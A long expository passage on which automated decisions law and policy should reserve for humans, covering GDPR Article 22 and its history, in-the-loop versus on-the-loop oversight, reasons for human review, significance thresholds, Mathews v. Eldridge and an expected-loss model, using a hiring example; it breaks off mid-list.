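# Which decisions must be made by humans? Significance thresholds and the problem of divided decisions

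## What a rule requiring a human decision contains

A human-decision requirement is a rule that requires a human to make a certain decision, approve it, or at least be available to review it. Such rules appear in data-protection law, company policies, and military doctrine. Hardly anyone wants a human involved in every decision, because computers sort and filter too many things each day, so each rule covers only the decisions that matter enough. The level of importance at which the duty begins is the significance threshold. Before applying a threshold, someone has to define the decision whose importance is being assessed, which is hard in a process with many steps.

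Take an employer with one vacancy and 1,000 applications. The process runs as follows:

1. Software parses each application, which means that it turns a CV and a form into fields such as degree, last job and years of experience.
2. Five automated screens run in sequence. Each removes the applicants who fail one test, and only the survivors go on to the next.
3. Software ranks the applicants who remain.
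4. A manager reads the top ten and chooses one.

People could disagree about which step in this process is "the decision". The employer would probably point to the manager, who settles who gets the job. An applicant removed by the second screen would point to that screen, since nothing later could have helped her. Someone else might point to the cut-off below the tenth name, or to the afternoon months earlier when a person in the personnel department chose the pass marks. The decisions can also be counted correctly in three ways. Counting by vacancy gives one decision, which a human made. Counting by applicant gives 1,000, and in 990 of them no human read any of the file. Counting by screen result could give nearly 5,000, none of which involved a human.

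### Four questions

Anyone who writes a rule requiring a human decision must answer four questions or leave them for others to answer. The first is what counts as one decision (the decision unit), which could be a single step, the final act, or the whole process leading to an outcome. The second is which decisions the rule covers (the threshold). The third is whether the human must choose, approve, or only watch (the human share). The fourth is whether the human must do this before the decision takes effect or afterwards, if the affected person asks.

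Suppose the employer's handbook includes the rule "a manager must approve every hiring decision". The threshold is clear enough, because the rule covers every hiring decision. The human share is only partly clear, because a manager can approve something by reading ten files or by clicking a button. The unit is undefined. If "hiring decision" means only the choice of the person hired, the employer already complies, but if it also includes rejecting an applicant, the employer breaks the rule 990 times per vacancy.

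The answers also affect one another. An employer who must have a human make each of 1,000 rejections has a strong incentive to limit the human's part in each to a few seconds. A rule that treats every rejection as a separate decision can therefore result in very little human judgement per decision, unless it also specifies what the human has to do.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers loosely use stock phrases to describe what part a human plays in a decision and when. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. They instead define the terms by cause and effect.

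A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare this to a gate. In the hiring example, no offer goes out until the manager picks a name. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output even if the person does nothing, but the person can prevent or change it. Baum and Laux compare this to a switch. An example is a recruiter who watches a dashboard while rejection letters go out automatically, and who can stop them.

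Baum and Laux discuss an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next level up, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Although the levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux consider them different in kind, because if the human does not respond, the process stops at the first level and continues at the second.

Whether a review happens before the decision takes effect matters more than how long it takes. If the employer holds all rejection letters until Friday and a recruiter can pull some out before then, she can still change the result for those applicants. An auditor who reads last month's rejections can only adjust the screening for next month's applicants. Baum and Laux would put both reviewers on the loop, even though the difference matters a lot to applicants.

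In decision support, software supplies information or advice and a human decides. The ranking is decision support if the manager treats the order as a suggestion and may read further down the list. A solely automated decision is one in which no human takes a meaningful part, as when the second screen removes an applicant and the letter goes out. The word "meaningful" matters because, as Baum and Laux point out, a person who has to click "approve" on every output is in the loop by definition but may exercise no judgement. The United Kingdom's post-Brexit version of EU data-protection law includes the phrase "meaningful human involvement". Under the provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone who assesses such involvement must consider how far the decision came about through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

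Researchers disagree about whether a person who can only veto a decision is in the loop or on it. Suppose the software proposed a single candidate and the manager could only accept or reject them. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, so this manager is in the loop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would place her on the loop. They model the human as an oracle, a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program may query. They count a query as real only if the program could still arrive at more than one output after it, and stopping the program does not count as an output. On that definition, a manager who can only veto is engaged in "trivial monitoring".

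A manager who chooses among ten candidates performs what Chiodo and colleagues call an endpoint action, in which the program leaves one real choice to the human and that choice is the result. They reserve "involved interaction" for setups in which the human and the program pass work back and forth. The manager might ask for more applicants with nursing experience, look at the new ranking, drop one of the screens and look again. Of the three arrangements, only this one would let her reach applicants the screens had removed. A reader therefore learns little about the human's role from the statement that an employer has "a human in the loop".

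### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known rule requiring a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, and it became enforceable in May 2018. Article 22(1), as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the data subject (the person whom the data concern) "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ...".

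The wording divides among the four questions like this:

| Question | Words in Article 22 | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | "a decision" | No definition: the manager's choice, each screen's rejection, or the whole process |
| Threshold | "legal effects", "similarly significantly affects" | Losing the chance of a job is a strong candidate |
| Human share | "based solely on automated processing" | Some human part, of unstated size |
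| Timing | "not to be subject to"; under two of the exceptions, "to obtain human intervention" | Before the rejection, or afterwards on request |

Timing needs two entries because the article contains exceptions. Article 22(2) lifts the rule when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing), when EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards that at least allow the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view, and contest the decision. Under Article 22(4), even a decision covered by an exception may not be based on especially sensitive data, such as health data, unless further conditions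 are met.

The employer might invoke the contract exception, arguing that nobody can read 1,000 applications for one post. It would have to show that automated screening is necessary. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) observes in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* that "necessary" in a neighbouring rule on contracts means more than "useful or profitable". If the argument succeeded, the screens could run without a human, and rejected applicants would instead have a right to ask for one. This would protect applicants much less in practice, because an applicant has to know that software rejected her before she can object.

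The phrase "right not to be subject to" is ambiguous. It could mean that solely automated decisions are unlawful unless an exception applies, so the employer has to involve a human before anyone complains. Or it could mean only that a person may object to them, so the software may go on rejecting people until someone does. The GDPR took the phrase from an earlier directive. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that most commentators on the directive read it as a prohibition in principle, while the legal scholar Lee Bygrave thought it might permit such decisions as long as the person did not object. Austria removed the doubt in its national law by writing that "nobody shall be subjected to" them. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, reads the GDPR as a prohibition and tells the public in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that such processing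 is permissible only under one of the three exceptions.

### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

Article 22 descends from the French data protection act of January 1978. Article 2 of the final bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two rules. Under the first, automated processing of information that defines a person's profile or personality may not be the foundation of a court decision that involves assessing human behaviour. The rule for administrative and private decisions differs by one adjective, saying that such processing may not be the *sole* foundation ("seul fondement"). On the natural reading, a judge could not rely on the computer's profile at all, while an employer could rely on it as long as something else also entered into the decision.

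Unlike their successors, the French drafters also based the threshold on the kind of judgement a decision involved, an assessment of human behaviour, rather than on how badly the result affected anyone. The rule therefore covered even trivial private decisions about someone's conduct, but not momentous decisions that involved no such assessment. Article 3 added a right for people to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing when its results were used against them. This was an early form of review after the fact.

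In 1990 the European Commission, worried that diverging national laws would hinder trade, proposed a common directive that adopted the French idea. It explained in 1992 that data processing could assist a decision, but "human judgment must have its place", which Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes as the rationale for what became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15(1), which Better Regulation reproduces, covers a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects a person and that rests solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to him", such as work performance or creditworthiness. In France, the word "solely" had marked the looser rule for administrators and companies, but the directive applied it to all decision-makers and moved the threshold to the size of the decision's effect.

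Companies could easily satisfy the directive. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests that an insurer that used software to refuse contracts might comply by printing a telephone number that people could call to ask a human to reconsider. He also found that hardly anyone had applied the provision in practice, so after nearly twenty years there was little guidance on what its words meant.

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, describe the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the directive, with a clear preference for systems that keep a human in the loop. The refinements to this provision were modest. The legislators removed the condition that the processing be intended to evaluate personal aspects, which widened the wording. They added explicit consent as an exception, which narrowed the protection. They also made human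 intervention a guaranteed minimum in the contract and consent cases, where the directive had required only suitable measures, such as a chance to put one's point of view. Both texts use the words "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux, writing about the GDPR alone, consider this negative wording insufficient because it requires only that a human was present in the chain, so a person who passes on the machine's output without thinking about it can satisfy it.

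### The granularity problem

From 1977 to 2016 the drafters changed the threshold, the exceptions and the safeguards, but they did not define "decision" in the provision itself. Courts have had to define it case by case. In *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The same gap affects the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux concede that which term applies to a human depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. They give the example of a car that waits for the driver's consent before it changes lanes but picks its own route unless the driver overrules it.

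The granularity problem is that whether a process meets a significance threshold depends on how finely somebody has divided it into decisions. Each of the employer's five screens can seem like a routine check that needs no human, but together the screens and the ranking decide the outcome for 990 of the 1,000 applicants.

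## Reasons for keeping a decision with a human

Whether the employer's second screen needs a human depends on what the human would be there to do. A recruiter could look for misread CVs or listen to rejected applicants, and these two jobs matter in different cases. There are at least five reasons for keeping a decision with a human. Four cases help to test them: a parking fine based on a camera image, the rejection of a job applicant by one of the five screens, a prison sentence, and a triage decision in which a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients who will die without it.

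### Humans catch errors

1. Automated systems make mistakes that a person could notice.
2. A person who reviews the output will correct more mistakes than she adds.
3. So a person should review any output whose mistakes would cost more than the review.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not reply. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent in these cases. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. If the two groups of cases were alike, human review greatly reduced the error rate, though it remained high.

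Reviewers can also make a good system worse. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives the example of the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. The guidelines could themselves have been too harsh, so these differences don't prove that judges erred. Huq also cites better evidence, from studies in which probation officers overrode a risk score and made predictions less accurate. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, lists other ways overseers fail, such as approving whatever the software recommends.

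A defender of human review can limit the claim to cases where the human knows something the software does not. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate. This answers Huq, but it means that review belongs where humans have extra information, which need not be where the stakes are highest. If software makes some high-stakes prediction more accurately than any available reviewer, accuracy is a reason to leave the reviewer out.

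### Someone must be answerable

1. A person who suffers a serious wrong has a claim against someone, who should accept blame, pay compensation or face punishment.
2. Software has no money to pay and no career to lose.
3. So a human must be responsible for every decision that could seriously wrong someone.

But an organisation can meet this demand with a scapegoat. Crootof and colleagues borrow two terms for such people. A "liability sponge" takes the blame for harm she may have had no power to prevent. She is a "moral crumple zone" if the blame also protects the system and its designers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed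 nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

The natural reply is to hold people responsible only if they had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. In the hiring example, whoever chose the pass marks is more likely to meet that condition than a recruiter who clicks through the results. One executive could answer for all 990 rejections without reading any of the files. This reason therefore supports having a named owner for every system that can do serious harm, but it supports having a human make each decision only if that human has real control.

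### A hearing by another person

1. A person who stands to lose something important should be able to put her side to someone who can understand it and change the result.
2. Only another person can understand it in the way that matters.
3. So a person must hear her, before the decision or soon after it.

Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, and she was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

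Huq accepts that the case is troubling but doubts that it justifies a right to human review. People whom the system had rightly refused would appeal too, and reviewers could not easily tell them from people wrongly refused. Those with money or know-how would also be more likely to appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest their children's low grades even when the grades are correct. Huq also denies that a human hearing is always more dignified, since a claimant may find it more humiliating to be sized up by a busy official than to deal with impersonal software. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a sympathetic response to Huq, suggests that public preferences may in time shift towards decisions made by artificial intelligence.

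However, an audit that lowered the system's error rate would not have given Taylor a home, because she needed someone to reopen her own case. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest such decisions. They model it on American due process and would add it to regulation of the whole system. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, although they concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly. A hearing should therefore probably start from the person's own account rather than the software's score.

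This reason depends on whether the person could say anything that would change the result. Huq observes that when the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, facts outside it make no difference. A driver who is allowed to plead an emergency can use a hearing to explain it, but if the rule allows no excuses, the driver can only dispute the facts on the list.

### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reason for keeping a decision with a human that does not depend on who decides more accurately.

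1. Among equals, those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement.
2. A judge can stand trial, but software cannot.
3. So software should not pass judgement on people.

Crootof and colleagues cite the article to support the view that humans might deserve a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

A judge has the same standing as a defendant because she lives under the same criminal law and would appear before a colleague if she broke it. Sceptics will object that this reversal of roles is often a fiction, since few judges will ever face trial for burglary and few housing officials will ever need housing assistance. But the equality at issue does not depend on how likely the roles are to reverse.

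The sceptic can also object that the people who write sentencing software live under that law too. The defender then has to maintain that an equal must judge the individual case as well as write the rules behind it. That is plausible when someone must decide how much blame a person deserves, but much less so when the only question is whether a car was parked on a yellow line. On this view, whether a human must make a decision depends on whether it passes judgement on someone, however large or small its effects.

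### Public power needs a human holder

1. A government may coerce people only through officials whom the public can question and remove.
2. Software cannot hold an office.
3. So an official must make the decisions by which the state coerces people.

But governments already coerce people through general rules. A legislature that fixes a penalty exercises power over everyone who pays it without considering them individually, and a minister who approves an automated fining system seems to do the same. Huq adds that people put their reasons into software beforehand, when they choose its data and goals. Human officials often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

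One reason to keep a decision with a human is that a rule cannot exercise discretion. If the law tells an official to weigh the circumstances, automating her decision gives that discretion to whoever configures the software. Huq grants that human deciders can keep legal criteria open to revision and that they slow the state down. For example, keeping humans involved in drone strikes might prevent the number of strikes from growing rapidly. He doubts only that these benefits require an individual right to a human decision, since other institutions could provide them. This reason covers discretionary coercion by the state but does not apply to private employers.

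### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Huq limits his argument to government decisions about individuals, made in high volume and with enough past data to make predictions. He concludes that a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgement after the software has classified the particular person. People choose the training data and the goal of every machine-learning system, so if any human contribution were enough, no decision would ever violate the right. By that standard, a rejection by the employer does not involve a human merely because someone once set the pass marks.

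Huq then considers the complaint that software treats people as members of a group. Suppose his laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. From another room, he believes the screen is blue because of the odds. A friend who walks past believes it because she can see it. If the screen were another colour, she would notice, but his evidence would stay the same. Huq thinks blame and deterrence may require her kind of evidence, because a person punished on group odds could not have escaped punishment by behaving well. Bail and parole decisions, however, are predictions, and statistics are an acceptable basis for those. It is also untrue that software has only statistics while humans always have individual evidence. The complaint is therefore a reason to keep software out of some verdicts about the past, but not out of most of the tasks governments use it for.

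Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. Statisticians call a risk score calibrated if, for example, about 20 per cent of the people scored at 20 per cent do what was predicted. Huq means something broader. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details to later work. Taylor would have a valid complaint if the system was defective, but not merely because it made a mistake about her. Her remedy would be an audit and a better tool, which would also help later claimants.

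He would still leave decisions to humans where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, as with employees whose performance no good measure captures. He would also leave them decisions with an ethical component, which include many of the questions that courts now settle. Like the French act of 1978, he reserves decisions for humans according to the kind of judgement involved rather than the size of the effect.

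Huq makes a strong case against requiring human review everywhere for the sake of accuracy, but his alternative has two weaknesses. First, he acknowledges that a tool generally cannot equalise all the common measures of false positives across groups at once. Someone therefore has to make a moral choice about which errors to equalise, and better calibration will not settle it. Second, wrongful rejections are hard to detect. An employer finds out how the person it hired performs, but never how the rejected applicants would have performed. The applicants with most reason to invoke the right he proposes would therefore find it hardest to prove a violation.

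### The MABA-MABA trap and the nine roles

Even when there is a good reason to involve a human, adding one may not achieve the purpose. Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It goes back to a 1951 study of air traffic control that listed the strengths of humans, such as improvising, alongside those of machines, such as routine work. A legislator who reads such a list may expect that adding a human to an automated process will combine both sets of strengths.

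Combining a human with software can just as easily produce the weaknesses of both. The human slows the software down but still has too little time to think. Long stretches of monitoring make it hard for her to stay attentive, and her skills fade because she rarely uses them. In 1979, staff responding to mechanical faults at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant uncovered the reactor core, which partially melted. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none measured whether water covered the core. Replacing the staff would not have fixed the instruments. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the human and the software as one system, and to begin by stating what purpose the human serves. They take no position on whether humans or machines should decide.

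They distinguish nine roles, which one person can combine:

| Role | What a recruiter in that role would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Restore an applicant whose CV the software misread, allow for unusual circumstances, or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the process when the software fails |
| Justificatory | Give rejected applicants reasons |
| Dignitary | Show applicants the respect of dealing with a person |
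| Accountability | Bear the blame or liability for wrongful rejections |
| Stand-in | Let the employer show that it has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help applicants use the system and understand its results |

Each role requires different powers. A recruiter who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives honest reasons must know how the software reached the result but need not be able to change it. A liability sponge only has to be present. The roles can also conflict, since a human whose presence shows respect may make the decisions less accurate. People may also disguise one role as another. For example, a profession that wants to protect its jobs may argue that it catches errors.

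### Four cases

The five reasons call for different humans, at different moments, in the four cases:

| Reason | Parking fine | Job rejection | Prison sentence | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | In unusual cases | If recruiters improve on the screen | If judges improve on the tool | If the doctor knows something extra |
| Answerability | Head of the parking authority | Whoever set the screens | The judge | The hospital, or a doctor with real control |
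| A hearing | Afterwards, on request | Afterwards, on request | Beforehand | No time |
| Role-reversible judgement | No, if the rule is fixed | Arguable, if the screen assesses merit | Yes | Weak, as triage does not assess conduct |
| Public power | For the scheme, not each fine | No, if the employer is private | Yes | For the criteria, in a public hospital |

The prison sentence and the triage decision have the gravest effects, but the case for having a human decide at the time is much stronger for the sentence. If software predicts survival better than a doctor with thirty seconds to decide, most of the five reasons give little support for leaving the decision to her at the bedside. People still have to settle beforehand whether the bed should go to the patient more likely to survive or the one with more years to gain, because that is an ethical question rather than a prediction. The parking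 fine costs the driver little, but she has a fair claim to a human reviewer if she stopped to let an ambulance pass and the camera did not record the ambulance.

A legislator who wants to require a human for every "significant" decision has to state what the human is for before she can choose the threshold. If she measured significance by effect alone, she would require a human for both a prison sentence and the allocation of a hospital bed, but not for a fine. If she wants humans to catch errors, the threshold should depend on whether they would improve on the software. If she wants them to give the affected person a hearing, it should depend on whether that person can add anything relevant. If she wants them to exercise public power, it should depend on whether the state is exercising discretion.

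## What makes a decision significant

Once legislators have settled what the human is there to do, they still have to decide how much must be at stake before the law requires one. Laws often define this threshold only as "significant", which can refer to at least six different properties of a decision.

### Six dimensions

The most obvious factor is the size of the effect, meaning how much money, health, liberty or opportunity a person loses. The other five do not reliably correlate with size.

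A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, duties or status. A parking fine has a legal effect because the driver now owes money, even though the sum is small. A job applicant usually has no right to the job, so a rejection does not change her legal position, although it may keep her out of a career. Courts can establish a change in legal position more easily than they can judge how serious a disappointment is, but legal effect is only a rough guide to a decision's importance.

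Reversibility and duration are easy to confuse. An effect is reversible if someone can later put the person back where she would have been. Its duration is how long it lasts if nobody does. A false entry on a credit record may stay there for years, but a clerk can delete it in a minute. If software wrongly suspends a driver's licence for one day and she misses her father's funeral as a result, the suspension is short but nobody can undo the harm. Reversibility matters most for the timing of review, because there is less need to review a decision beforehand if a later review can restore everything.

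The affected person's vulnerability matters because the same loss harms some people more than others. A mistaken €50 deduction from a benefit payment may annoy one claimant and leave another without food for the week. A rule that accounts for this has to depend on the person as well as the kind of decision, but the software making the deduction may have no data about the claimant's savings.

A shared mistake does more harm when it affects more people, even though the number of people doesn't change what each of them suffers. If the employer's second screen misreads foreign degrees, it will probably misread all of them. Article 22 gives no weight to the number of people affected, because its test is only how a decision affects "him or her".

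The legislator then has to combine the dimensions. If any one were enough, a human would have to approve every parking fine, because it has a legal effect, and every deletion of an unused account, because it is permanent. If she required all six, job rejections would fall outside the rule. Some statutes avoid this by listing the kinds of decision they cover.

### How European regulators read "similarly significantly affects"

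The EU's data protection authorities explained their reading of Article 22 in the guidelines WP251. Their examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. They think the word "similarly", which was not in the 1995 directive, means that any other effect must have an impact comparable to that of a legal effect.

Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, summarise the authorities' criteria. A decision meets the standard if it could do any of the following:

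- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices;
- have a prolonged or permanent impact on her;
- lead to her exclusion or to discrimination against her.

The guidelines give examples such as decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places.

These criteria leave much undecided. One of them uses the word "significantly" to explain what is significant. Because the criteria are alternatives, even a slight impact would be enough on a literal reading if it were permanent. The authorities cannot have intended that, since they also require effects great enough to deserve attention. In practice, regulators and courts have to compare each new case with the examples. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed more than 70 court rulings, regulatory decisions and pieces of guidance, and they describe a case-by-case assessment in which enforcers ask, for instance,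 whether the software used inferences about a person's behaviour and whether the result influenced that person's conduct.

Whether targeted advertising has a significant effect depends heavily on the person who sees it. The authorities think most of it falls below the threshold, such as a mainstream fashion shop's advertisements to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. An advertisement may cross the threshold, depending on how intrusively the company tracked people, what they expected, how it delivered the advertisement, and whether it exploited a known weakness. If a company regularly shows advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty, that person may take out a loan and fall further into debt, even if no single advertisement has a large effect. The authorities therefore seem to mean the whole series of advertisements, although Article 22 refers to "a decision".

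### Everyone the software could reject, or only those it does

Suppose the employer's first screen checks for a required licence and rejects 50 of the 1,000 applicants. If potential effects make a decision significant, the screen makes a significant decision about all 1,000, because it could have rejected any of them, whereas if only realised effects count, it does so only for the 50. A recruiter who needs two minutes per file would spend more than 33 hours on review under the first reading and 1 hour and 40 minutes under the second. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on multi-stage profiling, lists this choice between potential and realised effects among five difficulties in applying Article 22.

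The legal sources differ on whether a decision must actually affect someone significantly or only have the potential to. Article 22 concerns a decision that "significantly affects" a person, which suggests an effect that actually happens. The test in WP251, however, is whether the decision has the potential for such an effect. A 2020 position of the data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg also fits the second reading. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna report that the authority considered software that decides which applicants stay in the process by analysing the writing in their CVs and cover letters. It said that employers could use such software only with the applicants' prior consent. Employers would have to ask every applicant, including those who will pass, because nobody knows in advance who will fail.

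The realised reading has practical advantages. An applicant who passes the screen has lost nothing, and a human check would only delay her. The employer can also comply without predicting the results. It can run the screen, hold the 50 rejections, and have a recruiter read those files before any letters go out. But a recruiter who reads only the rejected files will not notice that an almost identical applicant passed. To detect discrimination, the recruiter would also need to see at least a sample of the successful files.

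The realised reading also requires specifying what a rejected applicant has lost. There is only one vacancy, so if the employer removed the licence check and kept everything else the same, at most one of the 50 would get the job. If a significant effect meant missing out on the job, the check would significantly affect at most one person, whom nobody could identify.

The loss must therefore be the chance of getting the job. But if the job is worth €50,000 to whoever gets it, an average chance of 1 in 1,000 is worth only €50. WP251 avoids this result by treating the denial of an employment opportunity as serious in itself. This approach is reasonable for someone who applies for many jobs, especially if many employers use the same software. She may lose only a small chance each time and still be unable to enter an occupation.

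A sensible rule could apply the two readings to different duties. Before using the screen, the employer should test the software with all applicants in mind and inform all of them, since any of them might fail. It can then assign recruiters mainly to the files of people the screen has rejected.

### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a constitutional test that weighs the stakes against what a further safeguard would achieve. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could dispute this in writing before the payments stopped, but he could get a hearing with an administrative judge only afterwards. Getting a decision through such a hearing took more than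 a year. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

No software was involved, but the Court had to decide when the government must add another human safeguard to a procedure. It said that courts should consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
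3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge six to two. If he eventually won, he would receive all the missed payments, so only his income while he waited was at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials could stop welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on in the meantime. Disability benefits, by contrast, did not depend on financial need. The Court also thought a hearing would add little, since such cases usually depended on written medical reports. It considered the cost of offering everyone a prior hearing disproportionate to the benefit.

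The Court considered reversibility and duration as part of the private interest by looking at back payments and the length of the wait. Its treatment of vulnerability is less convincing. According to figures before the Court, the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in cash and other liquid assets in 1965. The Court acknowledged that a wrong decision might cause significant hardship, but it compared disabled workers as a group with welfare recipients as a group, so a disabled worker without savings got the same procedure as one with large savings.

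The test does not bind a private employer, but its factors fit the hiring example: the applicant's chance of a job, the screen's error rate, the improvement a recruiter would make, and the cost of the recruiter's time. The employer cannot offer anything like back payments, because it has probably hired someone else by the time an applicant wins a complaint. That strengthens the case for reviewing rejections before they take effect.

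### An expected-loss rule

The Court did not say how much weight each factor should have. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* treats the factors as adjustable parameters, and a simple version needs five of them:

- p is the share of the software's results that are wrong.
- q is the share of those wrong results that a reviewer corrects.
- r is the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns.
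- L is the loss from a wrong result.
- c is the cost of reviewing one result.

Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × L. A reviewer who corrects the share q of the errors reduces it by p × q × L. She also turns some correct results into wrong ones, which adds (1 − p) × r × L. Review is worthwhile if the net reduction exceeds its cost:

**p × q × L − (1 − p) × r × L > c**

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and each wrong decision costs €5,000. A human reviewer checks every decision, at €20 each, and corrects 40 per cent of the errors. She corrects 20 of the 50 errors, which saves €100,000, or €100 per decision. If she never overturns a correct decision, review is clearly worthwhile. But if she overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, she creates 19 new errors that cost €95,000. Review then saves only €5 per decision, less than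 the €20 it costs, so the employer should not use it.

| Correct results overturned (r) | Gain per decision before the cost of review | Smallest loss (L) that justifies review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €100 | €1,000 |
| 1% | €52.50 | about €1,900 |
| 2% | €5 | €20,000 |
| 3% | −€42.50 | None |

The last column is a significance threshold, and it depends heavily on the reviewer. If she overturns 3 per cent of the correct results, no loss is large enough to justify review, and higher stakes only increase the damage she does. When the software's error rate is 5 per cent, it produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, so review brings a gain only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. If the error rate fell to 1 per cent, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

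Reviewers may not often be this discriminating. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people frequently accept wrong recommendations from a model, which lowers q. People also sometimes rely on a model too little, which can raise r. They accept a recommendation more readily when the model explains it, whether or not the recommendation is correct. An employer who adds explanations to help the recruiter could therefore make her review less useful.

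The rule gives a different result if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. A wrongful rejection may cost an applicant €5,000, while letting an unsuitable applicant through may cost the employer only €500 in interview time. If a recruiter reviews only rejections and overturns 2 per cent of the correct ones, those mistakes cost an average of €9.50 per file. The gain is then €90.50 instead of €5, and review is worthwhile again.

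The employer could also limit review to doubtful cases. If the software is wrong in 20 per cent of the cases it marks as uncertain, review gains €320 per case at the original figures, even if the reviewer overturns 2 per cent of the correct results. Sargeant and colleagues warn that models are often less certain about people from groups that appear less often in their training data. If an employer withheld uncertain predictions from its recruiters, more of these applicants would therefore go through a slower process that depends more on which recruiter they get. For decisions under UK law, Sargeant and colleagues prefer showing the reviewer every prediction and flagging the uncertain ones, though they do not claim to know that this improves decisions.

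When the choice is between review before a decision and review afterwards, L should include only the losses that the later review could not reverse. For Eldridge, this was the hardship while he waited for that review, but for a job applicant it may be the whole value of the job.

The figures are often guesses. Sargeant and colleagues point out that when a model predicts whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime, nobody can check the prediction yet because the outcome hasn't happened. Nobody can ever check predictions about how people who were refused a loan or a job would have done. A bank may therefore know what a review costs but have no good estimate of p, q or r.

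Even perfect figures would leave out some reasons for involving a human. An applicant may value a hearing that treats her with respect even if the result stays the same, but under the rule a hearing matters only if it changes the result. The rule also leaves out the value of having someone who must answer for a mistake. And it requires a number for how bad every loss is, while people do not agree on how bad it is to spend a year in prison or lose custody of a child. A legislator could make up numbers for all these things, but the answer would then depend mainly on the numbers she chose.

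### Decisions that change a life

Some losses are hard to price because they change the person who would have to value them. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from 1984/85, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. In her "small" decisions, a person has no reason to prefer one option, as when someone offers her a bowl of identical sweets. The "big" ones have four features:

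1. The choice transforms the person's beliefs and values.
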